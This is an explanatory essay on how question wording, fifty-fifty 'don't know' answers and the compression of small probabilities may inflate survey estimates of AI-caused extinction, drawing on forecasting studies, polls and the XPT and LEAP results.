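Nobody can tell whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the true probability of extinction from AI. But researchers can test which question format gives more accurate answers for rare events with known frequencies. They could ask one group for the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge in percent, ask another group for it as one in X, with or without examples, and compare the answers with death records.

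In the interview, Karger tried this out on Luisa Rodriguez, using deaths from bee and wasp stings in the United States. She first guessed a chance below one in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

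Here the example raised the estimate at least 14-fold and made it much more accurate. Reference probabilities do not always push answers down, and they can help people reason, as Rodriguez did when she compared stings with lightning. However, Karger's example was within a factor of about six of the right answer, so even copying it would have improved on one in a million. With AI extinction, nobody knows whether a lightning strike, a car accident or a coin toss is closest to the right probability and would therefore be the helpful comparison.

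Wording affects how likely people think they are to be right on questions with checkable answers. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 two-option general-knowledge questions and judged their chances of being right. Some gave the probability that they had chosen correctly. Others said how many they would get right out of 100 questions about which they felt equally certain. The frequency question tended to produce lower and less scattered judgments, and fewer claims of complete certainty. Researchers can check whether the lower judgments are more accurate by comparing them with the share of answers the students got right.

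To compare formats properly, researchers also need a scoring rule that clearly distinguishes between small probabilities. The common Brier score, in the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use, is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If a rare event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance scores 1.92, and one who gave it a 1 in 30 million chance scores almost exactly 2. The two scores are close even though the second forecaster was far more wrong.

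They therefore recommended a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of p. Zero is again the best score, and worse scores are more negative.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.9 | −0.02 |
| 1 in 30 million | −17.2 | almost 0 |

The forecaster who says 1 in 30 million scores slightly better than the one who says 2% each time the event doesn't happen, and much worse when it does. Over many such events, their average scores are equal if about 1 in 660 of the events happens. The forecaster who says 1 in 30 million has the better average if the events are rarer than that, and the one who says 2% does if they are more common.

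The lower answer is therefore not necessarily the more sensible one. The superforecasters' median, about 1 in 263, is above that break-even point, so if they are right, the graduates' first answer was better than their second. If the true chance is one in a billion, the second answer was much better.

Forecasters who want to seem level-headed can also give probabilities that are too low. Superforecasters in the XPT gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute later reported that AI systems did so in July of that year. A single case can't prove the superforecasters wrong, but they also gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the scores that language models later reached on three other tests. On one of those tests, the superforecasters gave 7.2% and the experts gave 25%.

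Overestimates and underestimates may not be equally harmful in decisions about safety. Morris mentions that some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. The reader who suggested asking by orders of magnitude replied that people whose true estimate is 0.000001% are more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything so improbable. The follow-up makes this harder to judge, because the same group gave both 2% and 1 in 30 million, and it isn't clear which is their true estimate.

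Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher who works with the institute, has led a large experiment testing how people forecast events of low and middling probability when asked in different ways, and whether their answers are accurate. In September 2024, Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The team had answers from only a few hundred people, and he warned that the result might not last. He also said that they did not yet know what worked well, or even whether people do better when they think hard than when they answer without much thought. He guessed that examples spread across the whole range of probabilities would help, since few people deal with one-in-a-million chances in daily life.

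Even if one format clearly worked best for risks like lightning, it might not work best for AI extinction. Last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to this year's, but there are no earlier AI extinctions to count. Karger suggested moving gradually from one kind of question to the other. People could first estimate the chance that lightning kills a random person this year, and then the chance that it does so in 50 years' time, when medicine, buildings and the weather may all have changed. The old death rate is still useful for the second question, but less so. If a format keeps its advantage as the records become less relevant, there is more reason to trust it where no records exist.

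## Answers of fifty percent that mean "I don't know"

Someone who answers 50% to a question about AI extinction may have weighed the arguments and concluded that the chances are even, or may have no idea and be using "fifty-fifty" to say so. Researchers can't tell the second kind of answer from a real probability estimate. Because 50% is about 130 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, a modest number of these answers can make the public look much more worried than it is.

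### The surplus of fifties

In several surveys that asked for the chance of something unlikely, such as dying of breast cancer, the number of people giving each answer fell as the answers rose, as you would expect, but jumped at 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, called this jump a "blip" and ran two studies to find its cause. The blip appeared when people had to supply a number and vanished when they were given a scale with response options. If the people answering 50 had really believed that the chances were even, they could have said so just as easily on the scale.

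Their explanation is that an open-ended question lets people think in everyday phrases such as "fifty-fifty", which happens to contain a number, while a scale from 0 to 100 reminds them that the question is about a quantity. Wording also matters when people interpret someone else's probabilities. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 participants probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Participants were less prone to the blip at fifty percent when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

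Psychologists call the state of mind behind these answers epistemic uncertainty (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, 2000), meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* contrasts a juror who is unsure whether the defendant is guilty, because facts about a past event are missing, with a bingo player who needs one more number from a random draw to win.

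Results from the same work suggest that not every answer of 50% means "I don't know." About 200 people judged probabilities in 12 areas, always by comparing two possibilities, and rated how far each question depended on knowledge or on chance. They answered exactly 50% most often about football (49% of the time), baseball (41%) and soccer (37%), the areas they thought depended most on chance. They did so only 5% of the time for populations and 4% for oceans, where they thought the answer was a matter of knowledge.

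A likely reason is that 50% is often a good answer to questions about sport. If you know nothing about two teams, you have no reason to favour either. The outcomes "AI causes extinction" and "AI doesn't cause extinction" don't have that symmetry. Anyone who gave each of them 50% for lack of evidence would also have to give 50% to extinction from nuclear war and 50% to extinction from a pandemic. These probabilities of extinction would add up to more than 100%, although humanity can only go extinct once.

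### Asking people what they meant

The most direct way to find out whether an answer of 50% means even odds or "I don't know" is to ask. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, asked people for the percent chance that they would live to 75. In one round, it then asked those who answered 50% whether they believed they were as likely as not to reach that age. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) reports that 63% of them said no. This contradiction was even more common when the same people estimated the chance that the stock market would rise.

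In the 2008 round of the study, interviewers asked a similar follow-up question about shares. Of 15,727 respondents, 3,399 said there was a 50% chance that shares would gain value over the next year. When asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure about the chances, 2,124 of them (62%) said they were unsure. Another 2,998 respondents had answered "don't know" to the original question. So of the roughly 5,100 people who said they were unsure or didn't know, about two in five had first given an answer that looked like a forecast.

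These follow-ups went only to people who answered 50%, and people who answered 20% or 70% might have said they were unsure just as often. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked everyone. Their 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Respondents were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another number.

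Respondents with less education or lower numeracy were more likely to answer "50%". According to the analysis, this was because they more often said they did not know. Low numeracy may therefore raise estimates of AI extinction even when people make no mistakes with decimal points or conversions, because those who find the question too hard may answer "50%".

Bruine de Bruin and Carman also checked whether people's explanations were believable. Among people who have a real idea of their chances of surviving ten years, those who are older or sicker should give lower numbers. The "don't know" answers correlated less strongly with age, diseases and visits to specialists than the "good estimate" answers did, so people who said they did not know were apparently telling the truth.

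When older people estimate their chances of reaching some later age, answers of 50 percent that mean "I don't know" may not distort the average much, because many of their true chances are near the middle of the scale. But if the true chance of AI extinction is very low, every such answer is much too high, and no equally large errors in the other direction offset it.

### How the fifties change a mean and a median

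Suppose 1,000 people estimate the probability of AI extinction. Of these, 800 have some estimate in mind, and their answers average 3%. The other 200 have no idea and answer 50%.

| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1% | 450 |
| 3% | 200 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 15% | 60 |
| 50%, meaning "I don't know" | 200 |

The mean of all 1,000 answers is (800 × 3 + 200 × 50) / 1,000, or 12.4%. A newspaper could report that the public puts the risk at 12.4%, although nearly everyone with an opinion puts it at 5% or less. When the real estimates are this low, each additional 1% of respondents who answer 50 without meaning it raises the mean by about half a percentage point.

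The median rises too, but by less. Without the 200 fifties, the median would be the middle of the 800 real answers, which is 1%. With them, it falls between the 500th and 501st answers from the bottom. Since the fifties are all at the top, that is 62.5% of the way up the real answers (500 / 800), where people said 3%. So the meaningless answers triple the median and quadruple the mean. The change in the median depends on how spread out the real answers are; if the 600 lowest had all been 1%, the median would not have moved.

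The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how far fifty-fifty responses could explain the Rethink Priorities poll, which had a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. Suppose a fifth of the respondents answered 50% to mean "I don't know." They would contribute 10 points of the 26, and the other 80% would contribute 16, which gives that group a mean of 20%. The 15% median would fall 62.5% of the way up the group's answers, so at least three in eight of them would still have said 15% or more. Their estimates would be lower overall than the published results, but still far above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

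The mean of the remaining answers would fall to 3% only if about 49% of all respondents had answered 50% to mean "I don't know". 50% would then have been by far the most common answer, but the most common answer was about 1%. Fifty-fifty responses can therefore explain some of the gap between the public and the superforecasters in that poll, but not most of it.

### Other numbers that mean nothing

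People who don't know a probability don't always answer 50 percent. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, looked for uninformative answers at any percentage in a US telephone survey conducted between 1999 and 2001. Respondents imagined putting $1,000 into a mutual fund and gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later. They then gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than various amounts.

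An interviewer can use these questions to catch people contradicting themselves. Suppose someone says the fund will be worth at least $600. Her estimate of the chance that it will be worth more than $500 should then be close to 100%. Gouret allowed for people who use "lowest" loosely by accepting up to a 10% chance that the fund would end below the stated minimum. Even with that allowance, an answer of 50% is far too low, so either it doesn't reflect a definite belief or she misunderstood one of the questions.

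Across the three rounds of the survey, 236 people answered 50% to the first of these probability questions, and at least 150 of those answers (64%) were uninformative by this test. This proportion is close to the 62% in the Health and Retirement Study who said they were unsure about shares, although Gouret used a different method. The true proportion may be higher, because the test could only detect people whose first amount fell outside the range they had given.

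But 90 of the 240 uninformative answers identified by the test were numbers other than 50, most of them round numbers such as 20% or 30%. The people who gave those 90 answers were about 7% of everyone who answered.

Removing only the fifties therefore still leaves a lot of noise. Gouret showed this by measuring how closely the return people expected from the fund was related to the risk they saw in it. In one round, perceived risk accounted for 82% of the variation in expected returns among people whose answers were clearly consistent, but only 11% among everyone he could classify. Excluding the uninformative fifties raised the latter figure to 43%, and excluding all uninformative answers raised it above 60%.

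Answers of 0 and 100 may also mean "I don't know". *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* proposes that people who answer 0, 50 or 100 are very uncertain what the probability is. A model based on this idea performed better on answers about survival than the models researchers typically use.

In the Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly 0. Some of these people may be sure that AI will never kill everyone, and others may have no idea and choose 0 because the question sounds absurd. A meaningless 0 and a meaningless 50 cancel out in a median, because one is below the middle answer and the other is above it, but the 50 affects a mean far more if most real estimates are low. This is another reason to trust the median more than the mean, although the median could be too low if enough people use 0 to dismiss the question.

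### What researchers can do about it

The simplest remedy, which follows from the work of Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, is to show people a numerical scale instead of an empty box. For questions about AI extinction, the scale would also need room for answers below 1%.

Researchers can also tell respondents what 50% means. The forecasting questions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* defined 50% as "equally likely as unlikely", and anything lower as meaning that the event was more likely not to happen. This should discourage people from answering 50% when they mean "I don't know". But they still have no way to give that answer, so some may just choose another number.

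A "don't know" option would let these respondents say they don't know instead of answering fifty percent, but survey researchers disagree about whether it helps. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* lists many authors who argue that offering the option explicitly makes data less complete, less valid and less informative, and finds conflicting evidence on whether it affects quality. People who could have given a rough estimate may choose "don't know" because it is easier. A cautious person might also feel that nobody knows the chance of AI extinction, so the option could remove the estimates of some of the more thoughtful respondents along with those of the confused ones.

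Dropping the "don't know" answers also changes who is in the sample. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that people with less education and lower numeracy gave these answers more often, so the remaining respondents would be more educated and more numerate than the public. A pollster can report the median estimate among those who gave one, but should also report how many people gave none.

Researchers can keep the original answer and ask a follow-up question about what it meant. This works best if everyone gets the follow-up, since Gouret's results suggest that sending it only to people who answered 50% would miss more than a third of the uninformative answers. The wording also matters, because "unsure about the chances" describes almost anyone who has thought about AI extinction, including a forecaster who has studied the question for months and still thinks her 3% could easily be wrong. It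 would be better to ask whether the person thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and separately whether the number is an estimate or a guess.

People could also give a range instead of a single number. *Capturing richer information* points out that a single mark at the midpoint of a scale can mean either uncertainty or neutrality, and that a range can distinguish the two. Someone who thinks the odds are even might answer 45% to 55%, and someone with no idea might answer 0% to 100%. It is less clear how to use the wide ranges afterward, because the midpoint of 0% to 100% is still 50%.

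All these remedies have to be in place before the survey begins. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two procedures for correcting the distribution of answers in data already collected. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50 on a numerical scale, treat the rest of the fifties as surplus, and redistribute them over other answers. Comerford describes the surplus as going where there are fewer answers than a smooth curve would predict. The researchers tested the procedures on their own earlier data and then applied them to judgments by experts in groundwater pollution, so they evidently did not think the problem was limited to laypeople.

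The procedures correct a group's overall results but can't show which of the people who said 50 meant "I don't know". They also depend on an assumption about what those people would otherwise have said, so they don't settle much about how large the public's real estimate is. In the example of 1,000 people, spreading the 200 fifties over the other answers in proportion brings the mean back to 3%. Spreading them evenly from 0 to 100 leaves it at 12.4%, because the replacement answers also average 50.

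### Fifties in surveys about extinction

No published survey seems to have asked people who put the chance of AI extinction at 50% whether they meant an even chance. Rethink Priorities doesn't mention an unusually large number of 50% answers in its written findings.

*Public opinion about existential risk* (2018) surveyed 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk about extinction from any cause. They answered by typing a percentage into a sentence, the open-ended format that tends to produce fifty-fifty responses.

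| Extinction within | Median | Mean | Share who answered 50% or more | Median confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 6% | 80 |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 13% | 65 |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 30% | 57 |

The share who answered 50% or more sets an upper limit on the share of fifty-fifty responses. Suppose all 13% who did so on the 100-year question typed exactly 50 and meant "I don't know." Removing them would lower the mean from 16% to about 11%. The median would stay above 1%, because only 36% of the sample answered 1% or less. On the 50-year question, the median wouldn't change. So fifty-fifty responses could account for a good part of the mean, but they can't explain why the typical American gave a number several times higher than the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100.

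High answers became more common as the period grew longer. People may have been giving real estimates, since more can go wrong in 500 years than in 50. But more people may also have been saying "I don't know", since they know less about the distant future, and their confidence fell as the period grew longer.

The confidence question used a slider from "I have no idea" to "I am totally sure". The researcher expected low ratings because people in earlier interviews had been very uncertain, but the most common rating was 100 for all three periods. That counts against the idea that most people chose a number arbitrarily, though 49 of them commented without prompting that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Someone who types 1% and claims total confidence may be sure only that extinction is unlikely. The survey reports confidence only for the whole sample, not for the people who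 typed 50, who matter most here.

Giving people a list of answers to choose from does not always lead to fewer high estimates, either. The same page describes 2017 studies by Spencer Greenberg in which people chose from 18 probabilities. Between 11% and 18% of them put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 50% or more, compared with 6% of those who typed their own number in 2018. The samples and wording differed, but if an empty box were the main source of high estimates, you would expect more of them from the people who typed their answers.

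### A coin flip or a guess

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that collected almost all the data needed to tell a 50% meant as an estimate from one that means "I don't know." The respondents attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he based the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he also co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk.

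Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies develop it largely without outside interference. This outcome is broader than extinction, and the assumption makes it more likely. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The middle range, 40% to 60%, was labeled "roughly a coin flip". They then rated their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to a "firm, unchangeable view".

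Before the talk, the median answer was in the coin-flip range. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so we can infer very little about the general public from their answers. But comparing each person's answers to the two questions could show what they meant by fifty percent. Those who chose the coin-flip range and called it a pure guess probably meant that they did not know, while those who chose it and were very confident probably meant an even chance. Average confidence was 2.72 out of 5, and only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident. Kestin and Soares report confidence for the whole group and by familiarity with the subject, but not for those who chose the coin-flip range, so we don't know how many of them were guessing and how many were confident.

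The label "Roughly a coin flip" may have attracted some of the undecided, because it is an everyday phrase much like "fifty-fifty" and was the middle option of seven. A numerical scale without such a phrase would have guarded better against the blip.

Someone who chose the middle because she had no idea should change her answer more readily than someone with a considered view. After the talk, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% moved up, none moved down, and confidence rose by 0.8 points on average. Many of these newcomers may have started with a guess and then found something to base an estimate on. They may also have held real but weak opinions, or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

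If many of the people who answered near 50 percent had meant "I don't know", that group should have changed their estimates more than the others did. Kestin and Soares found that people's estimates before the talk did not significantly predict who changed their estimates. This is weak evidence that answers near 50 percent were no more likely than other answers to mean "I don't know". But with 89 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a test for a steady trend from low estimates to high ones could miss larger changes in the middle.

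A larger, inexpensive survey could settle how many answers of 50% mean "I don't know." A pollster would randomly assign half of a representative sample to type a probability in an empty box and the other half to choose one on a numerical scale with room for small probabilities, then ask everyone whether their number was an estimate or a guess. If 15% typed exactly 50 in the box and 5% chose it on the scale, about two thirds of the people who typed 50 probably meant "I don't know." The follow-up question would show how many of the answers between 0 and 30% were also guesses.

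## Why small probabilities are overestimated and large ones underestimated

People's estimates tend to be too close to the middle of the scale: too high for rare things and too low for common ones. This pattern, called compression, may affect even people who understand decimals and mean exactly what they answer. If it affects answers about AI extinction, the public could give much higher numbers than superforecasters without being much more worried about AI.

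Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, the best-known theory about small probabilities, describes how people choose when someone has told them the probability. It doesn't directly explain the survey results, because survey respondents estimate the probability themselves.

### Weighting a probability and estimating one

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and 5 pounds for certain. The two options are worth the same on average, but 72% preferred the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. People were told the probability, so they didn't have to estimate it, but most chose as if it were higher than 1 in 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this overweighting, and warned readers not to confuse it with overestimating how likely a rare event is.

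In 1992 they proposed a formula for the weight w that a stated probability p has in a choice:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values give more weight to small probabilities and less to large ones. Their estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the value for losses, the formula gives these weights:

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the choice |
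|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

Weighting doesn't explain why the XPT graduates' median estimate is 2%, even though the formula turns the superforecasters' 0.38% into almost the same number, 2.1% (top row). The graduates weren't told that the chance was 0.38% or asked to choose between gambles. They estimated the probability themselves, and that estimate is the formula's input. If a graduate who believes 2% makes choices that fit the formula, she will treat the risk as if it were about 6%. So weighting may affect how much people would pay to reduce the risk, or which laws they would support.

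The overweighting also depends on how people learn the odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues had some participants read the probabilities, while others pressed buttons on a screen and saw what each option paid. Those who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted. Small samples partly explain this, since someone who tries an option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Nobody has experienced AI extinction, and people know of it only from descriptions, so it isn't obvious which of these findings applies. Anyone who explains high extinction estimates by saying that people overweight small probabilities is therefore relying on a finding about choices, and that finding can reverse when people learn the odds from experience.

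But people's estimates do show a similar curve. In *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty*, Foster, Frijters and colleagues (2018) had participants bet on one of five cars in a simulated race. At the start and at three pit stops, participants estimated how many times out of 1,000 their car would win from that point. They couldn't look up the true odds, but the researchers could find them by simulating the rest of the race repeatedly. Participants' estimates were too high when their car had little chance of winning and too low when it was likely to win. Practice over six races helped only a little. Participants who were less sure of their estimates adjusted them less when the true odds changed.

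### Deaths from botulism and heart disease

The classic evidence of compression in estimates comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked 74 people, recruited through a campus newspaper in Oregon, how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. For scale, they told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000.

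| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, after hearing about car accidents | Estimate, after hearing about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few enormous answers don't distort much. They rise with the true numbers, but far too slowly. Heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people as botulism, but the ratio was 68 in one group's estimates and 244 in the other's.

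The group that heard the larger reference number also gave larger estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. It overestimated causes with fewer than about 800 deaths a year and underestimated more common ones. The other group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 250 deaths a year. The United States had about 205 million people at the time, so these numbers correspond to yearly chances of death of about 1 in 256,000 and 1 in 820,000.

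This makes the study hard to apply directly to AI. Heart disease killed about 0.36% of the population each year, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction, yet participants underestimated deaths from heart disease by a factor of about 30. So people evidently don't overestimate every probability below 1%. Among causes of death, 0.36% a year is near the top of the range, while on a scale from 0 to 100% it is near the bottom. Whether people overestimate something depends on what they compare it with and on the scale they use. That fits the follow-up to the XPT, where a new format and a list of rare events lowered the graduates' median from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

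Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people compressed their estimates less for things they knew better. In other experiments, participants looked at pairs of items and said how many times more common one was than the other. They tended to underestimate ratios larger than 50 to 1 for causes of death. For occupations, such as nurses and rabbis, they underestimated only ratios of about 1,000 to 1, and for common English words they didn't underestimate the ratios at all. People read words all day, meet fewer workers and see very few deaths. The result for words also shows that participants were willing to write large numbers, so reluctance to write them can't be the main reason for their errors about deaths.

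Participants also gave very different estimates for causes that were about equally common. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, but the group that heard about car accidents put tornado deaths at 688 and lightning deaths at 128. The researchers attributed such differences partly to vividness and news coverage. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) found no reliable overestimation of dramatic causes in later studies from Germany and Switzerland. This result isn't evidence against compression, because Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, and compression doesn't change a ranking.

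### Small groups that look large

Compression also appears when people estimate the size of social groups. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) examines a January 2022 survey in which the polling firm YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 Americans what share of US adults belonged to various groups.

| Group | True share | Mean guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 1% | 21% | 12% |
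| Muslims | 1% | 27% | 20% |
| Residents of New York City | 3% | 30% | 22% |
| People who read a book in the past year | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| Smartphone owners | 85% | 76% | 80% |

The Americans who overestimated the size of the minorities in the first two rows also greatly overestimated the number of New Yorkers and underestimated the number of people who read books. David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis have argued that researchers were too quick to explain errors about minorities by prejudice or a sense of threat, because people make similar errors about groups that nobody sees as a threat. An answer of 15% for AI extinction may likewise be weaker evidence of fear of AI than it appears.

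As Navarro points out, people mostly ranked the groups correctly. They knew, for example, that vegetarians outnumber transgender people, though they greatly overestimated both shares.

### What random error can do

In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error alone can make people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If the right answer is 1%, an estimate can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by up to 99, so errors raise the average estimate. Near 100% they lower it, and near 50% they roughly cancel out.

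They also showed that the bias can seem to change direction when researchers sort the same data differently. If researchers average people's answers for events that have a 1% chance, random error will make the average too high. If they instead count how many of the events to which people gave 1% happened, they will find more than 1%, because some of those events had a higher chance and got a low answer by mistake. The answers will then look too low. Comparisons between the public and superforecasters start from the superforecasters' answers. If their lowest answers are also partly random, some of those answers are too low for the same reason.

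Navarro illustrates the effect of random error with a deliberately crude simulation. Half of the respondents know the right answer, and the other half pick a random number between 0 and 100%. If the right answer is 1%, the mean will be about 25%.

The median, by contrast, stays at or very near the right answer while fewer than half of respondents guess, then rises quickly once more than half do. Suppose everyone who doesn't guess gives 0.38% for AI extinction. If 51% of respondents guess, the median is 2%, as in the XPT. If 59% guess, it is 15%, as in the Rethink Priorities poll. In a model like this, groups with nearly the same share of informed people could have very different medians.

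But wrong guesses about small groups seem to cluster toward the low end rather than spread evenly. If guesses were random, 57% of respondents would have to be guessing to produce YouGov's median of 12% for transgender people, and the mean would be 29%. The actual mean was 21%. The XPT graduates' median for 2030 was 0.001%, which is impossible in this model if more than half of them were guessing.

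Random error also explains inaccurate medians less well than inaccurate means. If each person is as likely to guess too high as too low, the middle answer stays right no matter how large the errors are. The medians in YouGov's survey were also far too high for small groups, so something must push people's answers in a particular direction.

### Why uncertainty pulls answers toward a typical value

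One possible explanation is cognitive uncertainty, or people's doubt about their own judgment. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked 700 people how much various gambles were worth to them and how sure they were of those valuations (results reproduced in Woodford 2025, *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*). If the chance of winning a prize rose from 10% to 90%, a person who cared only about average winnings would raise their valuation by 80% of the prize. People with no doubt about their valuations raised them by about 52% of the prize, and those with the most doubt by only 27%.

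People were told the probabilities in these gambles, so the results alone are about weighting. But Enke and Graeber found the same link between doubt and compression when people drew conclusions from evidence and when they forecast economic variables. This suggests that weighting and compression may have a common cause, even though they affect different things. People who are unsure move their answers toward a default, and answering fifty-fifty may be an extreme case of this.

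Woodford uses log odds to show how this could happen. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log odds of 0, a 1% chance about −4.6 and a 0.1% chance about −6.9. Like a logarithmic scale, log odds spread out very small probabilities.

Suppose someone has an impression of an event's log odds that is right on average but imprecise. She also has some idea, from experience, of what log odds are typical for events of this kind. Her best estimate is a weighted average of her impression and the typical value. The weight on her impression is σ² / (σ² + ν²), where σ² is the variance of the log odds among such events and ν² is the variance of the errors in her impression. If the variances are equal, each gets half the weight. If her impression is perfectly precise, it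 gets all the weight and there is no compression.

Woodford then converts the result from log odds back to a probability, which compresses it a little more. The outcome has this form:

logit(answer) = g × logit(p) + (1 − g) × logit(anchor)

Here p is the true probability, and the anchor is the probability toward which people's answers move. It doesn't have to be a number they have seen. The value of g, from 0 to 1, measures how closely answers follow p. When g is 1, answers match p exactly, and when g is 0, everyone gives the anchor. When g is less than 1, people overestimate probabilities below the anchor and underestimate those above it. Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney reported in 2012 that a formula of this kind fitted data from many experiments in which people estimated probabilities, frequencies or proportions.

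If this account is right, compression is a sensible response to ignorance. People with only a vague impression of a probability make smaller errors on average if they shift their estimates toward a typical value, though they will then usually overestimate rare events. The account can also explain why the crossover moves. It is near 50% in experiments where small and large proportions are equally common, and it should be lower where most of the true values are small, as with causes of death. Nobody knows what probability people would consider typical for AI extinction, so we can't use the theory to work out which value their estimates are pulled toward.

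### Applying the formula to AI extinction

Suppose that the superforecasters' 0.38% is the true probability, that g is 0.7 and that the anchor is 50%. The log odds of 0.38% are −5.57. The log odds of the anchor are 0, so its term is zero, and the log odds of the answer are 0.7 × −5.57 = −3.90. The odds are therefore e^−3.90 = 0.0203, and the probability is 0.0203 / 1.0203 = 2.0%, which matches the XPT graduates' median.

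Compression of this strength would account for the entire fivefold gap in the XPT, without any difference in how dangerous people think AI is. To reach the 15% in the Rethink Priorities poll, g would have to be about 0.31. That is strong compression but not unusual, since with the same 50% anchor, YouGov's median guesses imply a g of 0.43 for the share of transgender people in the population and 0.30 for the share of Muslims. If Americans compressed the probability of AI extinction about as much as they compress the share of Muslims, they would estimate a true 0.38% as roughly 15%.

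These values of g are weak evidence for the formula, because you can choose a value of g that closes almost any gap between two groups. The formula also has to work, with the same values, on a question that wasn't used to choose them, ideally one with a large probability, where compression should lower people's answers.

### A disaster that the public thinks less likely

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked superforecasters, experts and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

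The public's estimate is therefore higher than that of superforecasters for extinction from AI, which superforecasters consider very unlikely, and lower for a smaller AI disaster that they consider likely. A general fear of AI should raise both estimates, while compression should raise the estimate for extinction and lower the one for the smaller disaster.

But the formula with g = 0.7 and an anchor of 50% turns 70% into 64%, far above the public's 35%. Lowering g moves the answer closer to 50% but never below it, so an answer of 35% requires a lower anchor. An anchor of about 10.5% with g at about 0.51 gives 2% for extinction and 35% for the harm event.

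The formula has two adjustable values, so it can match almost any two numbers, and that agreement is not evidence for it. The XPT's other questions provide a modest check because they were not used in the fit. The table uses the superforecasters' medians as the true probabilities.

| Question | Superforecasters | Formula with g = 0.7, anchor 50% | Formula with g = 0.51, anchor 10.5% | Public's actual median |
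|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Major AI harm event by 2050 | 70% | 64% | 35% | 35% |

Both versions do fairly well for extinction from any cause and are somewhat too low for AI extinction by 2050. They do badly for 2030, where the version that fits the LEAP answer gives a number 30 times higher than the graduates' median.

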